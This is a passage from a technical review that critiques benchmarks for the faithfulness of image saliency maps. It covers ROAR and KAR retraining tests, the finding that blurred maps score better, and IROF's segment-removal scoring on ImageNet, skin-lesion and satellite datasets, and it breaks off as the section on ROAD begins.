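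The basic methods did poorly partly because of how the ranking treated negative values. It kept the sign, so the last tenth of the pixels to be removed were those with the most negative values, which can matter a great deal. The Birdsnap results fit this explanation well, since both ends of the Integrated Gradients ranking were informative. Networks trained on only the top tenth of the pixels reached 62.6% and those trained on only the bottom tenth reached 60.3%, compared with about 38% for a random tenth. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values first, which orders the pixels the same way as ignoring the sign, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Squaring alone still produced much smaller gains than SmoothGrad-Squared.

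The pattern of deleted pixels may also contribute, since it can reveal the class to a retrained network, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

### Keeping the top pixels instead

The companion test, keep and retrain (KAR), replaces all but the top-ranked pixels, so high accuracy after retraining counts in a method's favor. Hooker and colleagues considered KAR weaker than ROAR because it gave the methods similar scores. But Sarpong and Commey present both tests as among the more defensible measures of faithfulness, since they control for unfamiliar images.

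The KAR figures nearly reverse the ROAR ranking and deserve more attention than they got. With 10% of the pixels kept on Birdsnap, all 12 basic and averaged methods beat the random order, which gave 37.2% accuracy. SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients was best, with 65.4%, and VarGrad applied to Guided Backpropagation was worst, with 47.8%. In ROAR at 90% removal, VarGrad applied to Guided Backpropagation was the best of the 12, and SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients was the second-worst. The rank correlation between the two tests is −0.90 on Birdsnap and −0.76 on Food-101.

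A likely reason is how the top pixels are arranged. If they are scattered, keeping them preserves a sparse sample of the whole photograph, and removing them loses little information because neighbouring pixels are nearly the same. If they form a solid patch over the bird, removing them removes the bird, while keeping only a tenth of the photograph may show just part of it. If this explanation is right, the claim that Integrated Gradients is no better than a random guess holds in one direction of the test but fails badly in the other.

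### Whether the retrained network is the right one to test

A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, objected that ROAR does not measure faithfulness to the original network, because it tests newly trained ones. The reviewer asked about a network that classifies digits using only telltale marks in the corner of the image. A faithful map would highlight the corner, so ROAR would blank it in every image. A new network could then learn to recognize the digits themselves, so its accuracy would stay high and the faithful map would score poorly. A map that also highlighted the digit would score better, even though the original network did not use the digit.

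Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original but argue that the result is still meaningful. If accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels were useless to the original network or other pixels contain the same information. This argument justifies good scores better than bad ones. In the reviewer's example, accuracy stays high even though the original network used only the removed pixels.

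The defence also assumes that networks with the same architecture and training data learn to use much the same features. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) state this assumption explicitly in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* and build on it. DiffROAR, their version of ROAR, trains one network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked ones, then subtracts the second accuracy from the first. A random ranking should score zero on average.

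When less than 40% of the pixels were kept, the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful to ordinary ResNets than those with the smallest, both on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet. Negative gradients cannot explain this result, because Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient and ignored its sign. But the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful to networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images altered slightly to provoke mistakes. The same was true for an ordinary, much simpler network on photographs of house numbers.

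Whether gradients mark useful pixels therefore depends on the network and the dataset. Hooker and colleagues tested only ordinary ResNet-50s, so applying their conclusion about gradients to other networks requires a new test.

### Redundant pixels

Retraining makes it easier for a network to find substitutes for what is missing. In the photograph of two goldfish, a network might have relied on only one fish. A faithful map would highlight that fish, but once that fish is removed, a retrained network could use the other, and the map would seem to have marked nothing important.

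Hooker and colleagues recognised this, so they test several removal levels. Accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is removed, as it did in the toy dataset. They accept that this is not enough for a model that does not use some of its inputs, such as a simple rule based on only one of two equivalent features. For such a model, the tester would have to recompute the maps after each retraining. Their experiments were too large for that, and they considered it unnecessary for deep networks, which can use every pixel.

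In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) tested text classifiers with Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the importance values after each retraining. It typically masks the top 10% of the words, retrains the network, and uses the new values to choose the next 10%. If two words carry the same information, the second should move to the top of the ranking once the first is masked. On the 16-feature toy data, ranked by a linear model's weights, plain ROAR gave a worse curve than the ideal order, while the recursive version matched it exactly. On a dataset of very long texts about diabetes, gradients beat a random order only in the recursive version.

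Madsen and colleagues sensibly conclude that, in plain ROAR, accuracy clearly below the random curve is evidence of some faithfulness, while accuracy at or above it leaves the question open. By that standard, the 2019 results do not show that Integrated Gradients is unfaithful. Recursive ROAR requires more computation, and after the first round its maps explain retrained networks, so the test moves even further from the network that the user wanted to understand.

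### The advantage of blurry maps

Good scores have also been questioned. In 2019, two of the NeurIPS reviewers suspected that ROAR might favour coarse maps over fine-grained ones and asked for a test with Grad-CAM, but the published comparison does not include one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) examined this suspicion.

Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that altering a saliency map without using the network, the image or the label cannot add information about the network to the map. If such an alteration improves a method's ROAR score, the improvement cannot come from added information about the network.

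A two-pixel example proves that this can happen. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label is the value of the first pixel. One network's map is (2, 1), which ranks the first pixel higher, and another network's map is (1, 2). The tester removes the top-ranked pixel and retrains. With the first map, the first pixel is gone, so the new classifier can only guess and is right 50% of the time. With the second map, the first pixel remains and accuracy is 100%. The average accuracy across the two maps is 75%.

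Now suppose we replace both values in each map with their sum, then subtract a tiny amount from the second. Both maps become (3, slightly less than 3). They no longer contain any information about which network they came from, yet the tester now always removes the first pixel and accuracy is always 50%, the best possible ROAR score. The example is contrived, since subtracting the tiny amount from the first value instead would have given the worst possible score. It shows that a map can score better without being more informative, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens with real images.

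In one experiment, Song and colleagues used no saliency method. They removed either random pixels or one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area from the bird photographs in CUB-200, then retrained the network. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.756 | 0.659 |
| 30% | 0.727 | 0.438 |
| 50% | 0.710 | 0.282 |
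| 70% | 0.677 | 0.171 |
| 90% | 0.620 | 0.053 |

Neither choice uses information about the network, but a rectangle covering 30% of the photograph does more damage than scattered pixels covering 90%, because the rectangle can hide the bird entirely.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing saliency maps slightly and repeated the test. They made 81 comparisons, using nine kinds of map, including controls, on three datasets at three removal levels. A Gaussian blur lowered the accuracy after retraining, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of them. Max-pooling, which replaces each value with the largest in its immediate neighbourhood, did so in 74. On ROAD, which fills the gaps less conspicuously, the blur improved 78 of the 81 scores and max-pooling improved 76. The effect was consistent, but many of the individual improvements were small. The exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already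 coarse and showed no clear pattern when blurred further.

They also measured each map's total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is low for a blurry map. Across the unblurred methods, a linear fit on total variation alone explained 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the removal level.

An improvement after blurring does not necessarily mean the test is faulty. Gradient maps are noisy from one pixel to the next, and averaging neighbours may give a better estimate of which region matters. By the theorem, blurring adds no information about the network, but a blurred map could still rank regions better using the information it already has. The high correlation with total variation could have a similar explanation, since good methods might happen to produce smooth maps. The random rectangle's result is much harder to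 explain this way, because the rectangle contains no information about the network.

In the 2019 study, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad deleted whole objects, while the two controls deleted scattered dots and thin edges. The study had no control that ignored the network and also deleted solid patches, so its results cannot show how much of the lead, 11% against 64% on ImageNet, reflects knowledge of the network and how much comes from removing pixels in clumps. The measurements are still valid and show that both variants find areas without which objects are very hard to recognise. But they are weak evidence that either variant explains a particular network better than Integrated Gradients does.

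Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation next to the ROAR or ROAD score and not ranking methods by the score alone. They do not advise abandoning either benchmark. A random-rectangle control would also be useful. It needs no saliency maps but does need its own retraining.

### The cost of retraining

ROAR trains 25 networks for each saliency method, five at each of five removal levels. In *IROF*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) assumed that training one ResNet-50 on ImageNet takes 29 hours with eight Tesla P100 graphics processors, so one method takes 725 hours, or about 30 days. They estimated 241 days for their full comparison, which corresponds to eight rankings, from six saliency methods and two controls. They left ROAR out of their study for this reason and proposed IROF, which removes image segments and needs no retraining.

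At the same speed, the 900 ImageNet trainings in the 2019 study would have taken one such machine almost three years. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports training a ResNet-50 in about 20 hours on newer hardware, four V100 processors. Even at that rate, testing each method would take three weeks.

Most later users have therefore moved to smaller images. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods with three networks per removal level, 120 trainings in all, and used CIFAR-10 because that many trainings were not feasible on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues needed about 65 minutes to evaluate one method on a single GPU. In May 2026, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* used ROAR on CIFAR-10 to support a new method. With half of the pixels removed, accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than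 for any competing method. Given the findings of Song and colleagues, anyone interpreting such a lead needs to check whether the new maps are also smoother than the competing ones.

Another way to save time is to retrain only once. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant called Eval-X, in which the tester trains one substitute network on images with a random half of the pixels masked and uses it to evaluate every saliency method. The substitute is still a different network from the one being explained. Its training images also had scattered pixels missing, so an image with one large patch removed may again be unlike anything it was trained on.

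## IROF: removing image segments without retraining

ROAR is too expensive for most research groups, so Rieger and Hansen proposed IROF (Iterative Removal Of Features) as a test that smaller groups could run on a network they already had. They presented it in 2020 at a workshop on AI for affordable healthcare. IROF works much like region perturbation, but instead of squares it removes segments, whose borders tend to follow the colours in the photograph.

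Single pixels are poor units of removal because their neighbours carry nearly the same information. Removing one pixel from a goldfish's eye therefore shows little about how much the eye matters to the network. Deleting many scattered pixels changes the output, but partly because it covers the photograph in speckle. Deleting the whole eye at once removes its information and leaves no stray pixels from which the network could recover it.

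### How SLIC finds the segments

Rieger and Hansen use SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. It starts with a regular grid of centres, one for each segment the user asks for. Each pixel joins the closest centre in its neighbourhood, where closeness combines the difference in colour, d_c, with the distance across the image, d_s:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + m^2\left(\frac{d_s}{s}\right)^2}$$

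Here s is the grid spacing, and m controls segment shape. A large m produces compact, almost square segments, while a small m lets the borders follow changes in colour. SLIC then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats the assignment, usually about ten times. Finally, it merges stray fragments into adjacent segments, so the final count can differ slightly from the number requested.

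SLIC does not use the network and cannot recognise objects. Rieger and Hansen asked for 300 segments, a number they describe as ad hoc. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the average segment has 167 pixels, about twice as many as a square in region perturbation. A bird that fills a third of the photograph covers roughly 100 segments.

The IROF paper's claim that segmentation "bypasses the interdependency between the inputs" is too strong. Grouping pixels into segments deals with the redundancy between adjacent pixels, but different segments can still contain redundant information. One patch of a wing resembles the next, and a photograph of two goldfish contains the same evidence twice.

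### The algorithm

IROF has seven steps.

1. Divide the image into L segments with SLIC.
2. Compute the saliency map and average its values within each segment.
3. Sort the segments from the highest average to the lowest.
4. Replace the top segment with the mean colour of the dataset, run the network and record its output for the class. Then replace the next segment as well, and continue until no part of the photograph is left.
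5. Divide each output by the output for the intact image.
6. Plot these ratios against the share of segments removed and compute the area over the curve (AOC).
7. Repeat for N images and average the areas.

In symbols, Rieger and Hansen define the score of a saliency method as

$$\text{IROF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_n, \qquad r_n(l) = \frac{p_n(l)}{p_n(0)}$$

where p_n(l) is the network's output for the class once the tester has replaced the l highest-ranked segments of image n, and A_n is the area over the curve that the ratios r_n(0) to r_n(L) form. Rieger and Hansen call this output the class score, but their ImageNet networks end in a softmax, so it is a probability. A high IROF score is good, because it means that the probability fell early.

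IROF differs from the region perturbation of Samek and colleagues in three ways besides the shape of the units. It continues until the whole image has been removed, uses one fixed colour (the mean) instead of random ones, and divides by the original output. Rieger and Hansen expect the division to make the score depend less on the network's initial confidence. They also argue that the mean colour moves an image less far from the training data than random noise does, and conclude that IROF does not measure a network's sensitivity to unfamiliar images.

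That conclusion goes too far, because Hooker and colleagues also replaced pixels with the mean colour, and their original ResNet-50 failed on almost every image once 90% of the pixels were replaced. Large grey segments may do less harm than scattered grey pixels, but the IROF paper doesn't measure the difference.

### A worked example

A photograph of a bird has four segments: head, body, branch and sky. The network gives the intact photograph a probability of 0.90 for the correct class. One saliency map ranks the segments in the order just given, and the probability falls to 0.45, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.09 as the tester replaces them. Division by 0.90 turns the five values into 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is

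$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1 + 0.5}{2} + \frac{0.5 + 0.2}{2} + \frac{0.2 + 0.1}{2} + \frac{0.1 + 0.1}{2}\right) = 0.34$$

and the area over it is 0.66.

Another map ranks the sky first, then the branch, the head and the body. The probabilities are 0.90, 0.81, 0.72, 0.18 and 0.09, and dividing each by 0.90 gives 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The area over this curve is only 0.39. Both curves end at 0.1 because the final image is the same plain grey rectangle whatever the order.

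With so few segments, the method of computing the area noticeably affects the result. A plain average over the four altered images gives 0.78 and 0.50 instead of 0.66 and 0.39. With 300 segments, the two methods differ by less than 0.002 unless the probability rises a lot.

### What it costs

Each image needs 301 forward passes, one for the intact photograph and one after each removal. Testing a saliency method on 100 images therefore takes 30,100 passes per network. Rieger and Hansen's main experiment compares eight rankings on five networks, for a total of about 1.2 million passes. That is slightly fewer than one run through ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs requires, and training a network takes dozens of such runs. ROAR takes much longer because it retrains networks, and they estimated 241 days for it.

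IROF is not especially efficient compared with other tests that leave the network unchanged. Deletion can be run with 225 passes per image, while region perturbation needs 1,001, mainly because of its ten repeated runs. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses about 100 segments instead of 300, which reduces the compute IROF needs to roughly a third.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, timed ten measures of explanation quality on satellite images. IROF was the slowest, at 13.3 seconds on average, about a hundred times as long as the 0.12 seconds it took to compute a Grad-CAM map. Computing a LIME map took even longer, at 28.6 seconds.

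### Where IROF first appeared

IROF is slightly older than the paper named after it. The January 2020 version of Rieger and Hansen's *Aggregating Explanation Methods for Neural Networks Stabilizes Explanations* (2019) already defines it under that name, and the two papers share most of their ImageNet experiments. The earlier paper mainly proposes combining several saliency maps into one. Its AGG-Mean method scales the maps to the same total and averages them. AGG-Var also lowers the value of pixels on which the maps disagree.

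Both combinations scored at least as high on IROF as every individual method, on all five networks. The researchers had introduced a saliency method and the test on which it scored well in the same paper. This is a reason to look closely at the evidence that the test works, though it does not make the scores wrong. The earlier paper also helps check the later one, because it contains figures that the later one omits or misprints.

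### The test against random removal

Rieger and Hansen reasoned that a good test should easily distinguish a real saliency map from a random ranking. They removed the 10% of each image that a map ranked highest, removed a random 10% of the same image, and compared the damage. They used a paired t-test to measure how consistent the difference was across images. The test's statistic, t, is the average difference divided by its standard error, so a large t is hard to attribute to chance.

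They compared IROF's segments with single pixels and with the squares used by Samek and colleagues. The table gives the t values for ResNet101. The figures for Guided Backpropagation appear only in the earlier paper.

| Unit and replacement value | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments, mean colour | 5.44 | 5.99 | 5.64 | 7.81 |
| Segments, black | 1.58 | 3.97 | 3.79 | 4.73 |
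| Squares | 2.77 | 2.97 | 3.02 | 3.32 |
| Pixels, mean colour | 2.10 | 5.00 | 0.49 | 3.26 |
| Pixels, black | 1.92 | 0.55 | 1.16 | −1.75 |

With about 40 images, t has to exceed roughly 2.0 for a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Replacing segments with the mean colour passes easily for all four methods and gives the highest t in every column. Removing single pixels does badly, and in one case removing random pixels did more damage on average than removing those that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The results suggest that removing segments is a more sensitive test than removing pixels, at least for this network and this share of the image.

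However, the paper reports its results carelessly. A caption states that all p-values for the gradient map are below 0.05, but the table beneath it gives 0.12 for replacing segments with black and 0.06 for replacing pixels with black. The text also states that IROF rejects chance with much higher confidence "for any configuration", but IROF with black had the weakest result of the five tests on the gradient map.

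In the appendix of the IROF paper, the tables for SmoothGrad and the gradient map are identical. The earlier paper gives different numbers for the gradient map, and these match the main text of both papers, so the duplicate is probably a copying error. The sample size is also uncertain, because the main text gives 40 images and the appendix 50, while the t and p values fit a test on 38.

It is also unclear how much of IROF's lead over squares comes from the shape of the segments. Rieger and Hansen describe filling the squares, like the segments, with the mean colour. Yet they attribute part of the advantage to avoiding random colours, which would make sense only if the squares had been filled with random colours.

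A more basic limitation is that a random ranking is easy to beat. Even a Sobel filter beats it by a wide margin on the full IROF score, as the next experiment shows. A high t value means that a map finds segments whose removal lowers the class score, but those segments need not be specific to the network under study.

### Scores on five ImageNet networks

For the main comparison, Rieger and Hansen used 100 randomly chosen photographs that the network classified correctly. The table gives the IROF scores as percentages, with the networks ordered from most accurate (Xception) to least accurate (VGG19). The row for Guided Backpropagation again comes from the earlier paper, whose other scores are identical to those in the later one.

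| Ranking | Xception | Inception | ResNet101 | ResNet50 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.1 | 60.3 | 61.0 | 65.5 | 68.4 |
| Sobel filter | 68.3 | 71.5 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| LIME | 74.0 | 74.0 | 67.6 | 66.7 | 73.4 |
| Gradient | 72.6 | 76.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 81.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 79.8 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 74.8 | 73.7 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 84.3 |
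| SmoothGrad | 75.0 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 83.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 73.5 | 78.7 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 86.1 |

All six methods beat the random order on every network, and all except LIME also beat the Sobel filter. Rieger and Hansen take this as evidence that the methods based on backpropagation capture meaningful information about the classification. But the margins over the Sobel filter are often very small. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients leads it by 0.2 points, and on ResNet50, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient lead it by 0.6.

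The edge filter alone closes 61% to 80% of the gap between the random order and the best single method, depending on the network. This is probably because photographers focus on their subject and leave the background blurred or plain, so segments with many edges tend to lie on the object. Greying out the object lowers the probability regardless of what the network has learned. On these photographs, IROF may therefore mostly measure how well a method finds the object.

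Guided Backpropagation has the highest score of the six methods on ResNet50 and the second-highest on VGG19 and Xception. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps barely change when random numbers replace the network's weights. Rieger and Hansen cite this finding to explain why the method's rank varies so much between networks. It seems more worrying that a method with this defect can rank first at all.

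The IROF paper calls the ranking of methods "relatively constant", while the earlier paper, with the same numbers, says it "varies considerably between architectures". Both descriptions have some basis. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient on all five networks, but Guided Backpropagation ranges from first place to last, and LIME from third to last. The rank correlation between the orderings of the six methods is 0.93 for ResNet50 and VGG19, but −0.14 for Inception and Xception.

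Many of the differences may also be too small to interpret. The caption lists all standard errors as below 0.05 but doesn't give the scale. If the unit is percentage points, the scores of the 100 photographs would have to lie within about half a point of one another, which is hardly plausible. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the limit is five percentage points, which is more than most of the gaps between methods. Paired tests between the methods would settle this, but the papers report such tests only against random removal.

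### The supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability

Less accurate networks tended to get higher IROF scores. Rieger and Hansen interpret a high score as a sign that a network is easy to interpret, so they infer a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They suggest using IROF to measure a network's interpretability so that hospitals could weigh it against accuracy.

The random control weakens this inference. Its score rises at every step from the most accurate network to the least accurate, from 50.1 to 68.4, although a random ranking contains no information about how any of them works. A probability that fell in a straight line to zero would score 50. VGG19's confidence falls much faster than that, even when the grey patches are placed at random. The simplest explanation is that grey patches disrupt the less accurate networks more, which raises the scores of all saliency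 methods on them.

Subtracting the random score removes the trend and, if anything, reverses it. Grad-CAM's lead over the random order is 23.4 points on Xception, 18.4 on Inception, 16.8 on ResNet101, 13.0 on ResNet50 and 17.7 on VGG19. Subtraction is a crude correction because a high random score leaves less room for improvement. As a share of that room, the leads are 47%, 46%, 43%, 38% and 56%, in the same order, with no clear relation to accuracy. IROF scores from different networks are therefore not comparable without the random control, and five networks are few for a general claim.

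### Skin lesions

The medical experiment used an Xception network pretrained on ImageNet. Rieger and Hansen retrained only its last layer to distinguish seven skin diseases, including melanoma, in close-up photographs from the ISIC 2018 challenge. The retrained network classified 66.4% of the test images correctly. The IROF scores are again percentages.

| Ranking | IROF |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 35.3 |
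| Grad-CAM | 35.2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 33.0 |
| Sobel filter | 30.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 29.2 |
| Gradient | 25.7 |
| LIME | 23.2 |
| Random | 19.2 |

The Sobel edge filter beats three of the six saliency methods. Rieger and Hansen mention two of the three, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient, and note that dermatology researchers have used gradient maps to check their networks. They conclude that SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM would be the most useful methods for doctors. But these two score only about five points higher than the Sobel filter, and the experiment did not involve any doctors.

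The paper also states that the ranking on skin lesions is identical to the one on ImageNet. It nearly matches the ImageNet ranking for ResNet101, where only the top two methods change places. But for Xception, the architecture used on skin lesions, the rank correlation between the two tasks is 0.54. Grad-CAM, for example, comes fourth on ImageNet and second on skin lesions.

All scores are much lower than on ImageNet, and Rieger and Hansen infer that skin diagnoses are harder to interpret. The number of classes could also explain the gap. A network with no useful information in its input can give each of seven diseases a probability of about 0.14, but each of a thousand ImageNet classes only 0.001. A fully greyed-out skin image therefore keeps more of its original class probability, which limits the area over the curve.

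The mix of diagnoses could have the same effect. About two thirds of the pictures in HAM10000, the collection behind the challenge, show ordinary moles, so always predicting "mole" would be right about as often as this network. If the network tends to predict "mole" when the evidence is weak, its probability for "mole" may hardly fall, whatever the tester removes. Rieger and Hansen call for more experiments because they trained on a small dataset.

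### What the segment averages hide

IROF reduces a map of some 50,000 values to a ranking of 300 segments by their average value, so it doesn't measure whether the map highlights the right pixels within a segment. Two maps with the same segment averages get the same score, however different they look. For example, if one map gives four pixels in a segment the values 8, 0, 0 and 0, and another gives them 2, 2, 2 and 2, both average 2.

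Averaging can also turn a noisy map into a better one than the user sees. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an artificial network with two input pixels. Its output peaks at 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and drops sharply if either changes noticeably. Both pixels are equally important at the peak, but Integrated Gradients sometimes gives one of them an attribution of zero. This happens because the method averages gradients along the path from the reference image, so its result depends on the network's behaviour far from the peak.

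Kapishnikov and colleagues found that, in photographs, sums over larger regions were more reliable than individual pixel values. A good IROF score for Integrated Gradients therefore supports a coarse reading of its maps, such as "the head matters more than the branch", but not an interpretation of individual bright dots.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* explains that a method that finds the few pixels with the greatest effect on the network might do very well on deletion but not on IROF, while one that finds the right regions might do well on IROF but not on deletion. It also notes that the IROF score, like the deletion score, depends mostly on the first removals.

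IROF also counts every segment as one step, whatever its size. If a segment of 50 pixels has an average value of 4 and another of 500 pixels has an average of 3, IROF removes the small one first, although the large one has a higher total (1,500 against 200). Greying out the large one would also remove ten times as much of the photograph in one step. SLIC's segments are fairly similar in size, so the effect is probably minor with the original settings, but it could be larger with an algorithm that produces very uneven segments.

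Rieger and Hansen report that preliminary experiments with another segmentation algorithm, Quickshift, gave similar results. They hypothesise that the choice of algorithm does not matter, but say a more thorough study is needed to confirm this. They did not publish a comparison of different numbers of segments either. With 15 segments, removing one might erase a whole bird, while with 3,000 the test would be close to deleting small groups of pixels.

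### When the probability rises

Rieger and Hansen write that dividing by the original output keeps the curve between 0 and 1, but this holds only if the probability never rises above its starting value. In an example from Klotz and colleagues, a network gave a satellite image a probability of 0.90 for farmland. After they blacked out a rectangle of the farmland, the probability rose to 0.99. The ratio is then 1.10, and the part of the curve above 1 subtracts from the area.

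The problem grows as the original probability shrinks. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.20 at first and 0.60 after a distracting object is removed, the ratio is 3. A few such images could pull down the average for a whole saliency method. Rieger and Hansen's ImageNet experiment avoided the worst cases by including only photographs that the network classified correctly, but testers who want to understand the network's mistakes cannot use that filter.

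### Saliency methods that also use segments

IROF may favour saliency methods that divide the image into segments themselves. One such method is XRAI, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, which first computes Integrated Gradients from a black and a white reference image. It then segments the photograph six times, at scales from fine to coarse, and builds the salient area by repeatedly adding the segment with the highest average attribution per pixel. IROF also ranks segments by their average attribution. XRAI uses a different segmentation algorithm, which should reduce the similarity but does not remove it.

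LIME has even more in common with IROF, because it greys out segments and measures the effect on the output. The evidence is mixed on whether this similarity helps LIME. In Rieger and Hansen's ResNet50 results, LIME is the weakest of the six methods, scoring only 1.2 points above the random order.

Borisov and Kasneci (2022), in *Relational Local Explanations*, got very different results for the same architecture on 50 ImageNet photographs. LIME scored 0.421, about twice as high as Integrated Gradients at 0.211, and the random order scored 0.179. In Rieger and Hansen's experiment, the random order scored 0.655 and Integrated Gradients 0.762. Such a large difference in the random-order control suggests that the two groups did not run quite the same test, even though both used SLIC and the same name for the score. The formula printed in the later paper can't be used to check this, because it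 divides the original output by itself.

Borisov and Kasneci's own method, which shuffles patches of the image, came first with 0.434. Its lead over LIME is 0.013, but the scores vary by about 0.2 between photographs. With 50 photographs, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the lead is not convincing without a paired test.

### Two implementations

Most researchers who use IROF will take it from a software library, and the libraries differ in ways that affect the score. The table compares the original settings with the defaults in Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, and attribench, a Python library for benchmarking saliency methods.

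| Setting | Rieger and Hansen | Quantus | attribench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | SLIC, 300 segments | SLIC | SLIC |
| Replacement value | mean colour of the dataset | mean | chosen by the user |
| Output recorded | probability | probability | class score before the softmax |
| Order | MoRF | MoRF | MoRF, with LeRF as an option |
| Steps | one per segment | one per segment | 100 |
| Score | area over the curve | area over the curve | area under or over the curve |

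The most important difference is that attribench records the raw class score by default, which changes in other classes' scores do not affect, though they would alter a probability. attribench's source code builds IROF on its deletion test, and users can restrict the test to a range of segments, such as the top 20%. Its documentation does not mention dividing by the original output. Quantus also offers Felzenszwalb's algorithm as a second segmentation method, and black, white or random replacement values.

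The handling of negative values can also change a segment's rank. If half of a segment's pixels have the value 4 and the other half −4, Rieger and Hansen's formula gives an average of 4 because it uses absolute values. In their ImageNet experiments they kept only positive evidence, which gives 2. Quantus keeps the signs by default, so the average is 0 and the segment moves far down the ranking. Rieger and Hansen report that discarding negative values made a negligible difference to their results. In ROAR, however, ignoring the sign moved three saliency methods from below the random order to slightly above it.

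Later papers add to the confusion when they restate the definition. Klotz and colleagues print a formula for the area under the curve but describe high values as good. Their tables show that they computed the area over the curve, because the random map has the lowest scores. The wording of *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) suggests that each step removes only the segment at that rank and leaves the higher-ranked ones in place. Taken literally, this would make the test useless, because every map would produce the same single removals in a different order and get almost the same score. The paper also describes the removal as iterative, so the wording is probably imprecise.

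### IROF on satellite images

The most detailed independent test of IROF is the 2025 study by Klotz and colleagues. They used the Quantus version on three collections of satellite images, with networks that label every type of land in an image, such as farmland and forest. The five saliency methods included occlusion (the sliding-patch method) and DeepLIFT, which resembles LRP but explains the difference between the network's output for the image and for a reference image. Higher IROF scores are better.

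| Method | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| LRP | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Occlusion | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

All five methods beat the random map on all three collections, but their order varies widely. Occlusion ranks last on BigEarthNet and first on DeepGlobe, and the rank correlation between these two collections is −0.95. The reversal may be largely noise, since only 0.03 separates the best method from the worst on DeepGlobe. IROF distinguished real maps from random ones here but was little help in choosing among the real ones.

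Klotz and colleagues then tested the measures themselves with MetaQuantus, a procedure that disturbs the images or the network's weights. A measure's scores should stay much the same after a slight disturbance and get worse after one strong enough to change the prediction. MetaQuantus combines the results into a reliability score with a maximum of 1. IROF averaged 0.60 over the three collections. The best of the ten measures, which checks how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, reached 0.79.

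A measure should rank an undisturbed case above a strongly disturbed one, but on BigEarthNet IROF did so only 1% of the time. Klotz and colleagues suspect that the altered images were too unlike the training data, and that large areas of the same land type made removal ineffective. A disturbed network may also lose confidence quickly whatever the tester removes, which would improve the map's IROF score. The random scores on the five ImageNet networks point to the same weakness.

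Repeated evidence is a particular problem in satellite images, because one type of land can cover most of the picture. In one example, the network's probability for farmland was still 0.98 after removing the 10% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, and 0.64 after removing the top half of all pixels, because the remaining farmland looked much like what had been removed. A type of land confined to a small corner disappears after a few steps, so its maps get better scores even if they are no more faithful.

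Klotz and colleagues therefore tried IROF on BigEarthNet with four combinations of removal order and replacement value. Removing the least relevant segments first (LeRF) and replacing them with the mean colour scored highest for reliability, at 0.75. Removing the most relevant segments first scored 0.64 with the mean colour, 0.61 with black and 0.58 with uniform noise. They recommend LeRF with the mean colour, but caution that a reliable measure is not necessarily valid. Since they tested LeRF with only one replacement value and on one dataset, its advantage may not hold for photographs of single objects.

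## ROAD: the order of removal and the information a mask leaks

On satellite images, IROF became more reliable when testers removed the least relevant segments first. The order of removal can also reverse a whole ranking of saliency methods. Rong and colleagues found such a reversal on CIFAR-10, traced it to the shape of the deleted regions, and designed ROAD (RemOve And Debias) to correct it.

The ROAD paper compared eight saliency methods on a ResNet-18 that classified 84.5% of the test images correctly. The methods were Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each used alone, with SmoothGrad, with SmoothGrad-Squared and with VarGrad. As in ROAR, deleted pixels were replaced with the mean colour, and new networks were trained on the altered images. Among the four variants of Integrated Gradients, the one with SmoothGrad ranked last under MoRF and first under LeRF.

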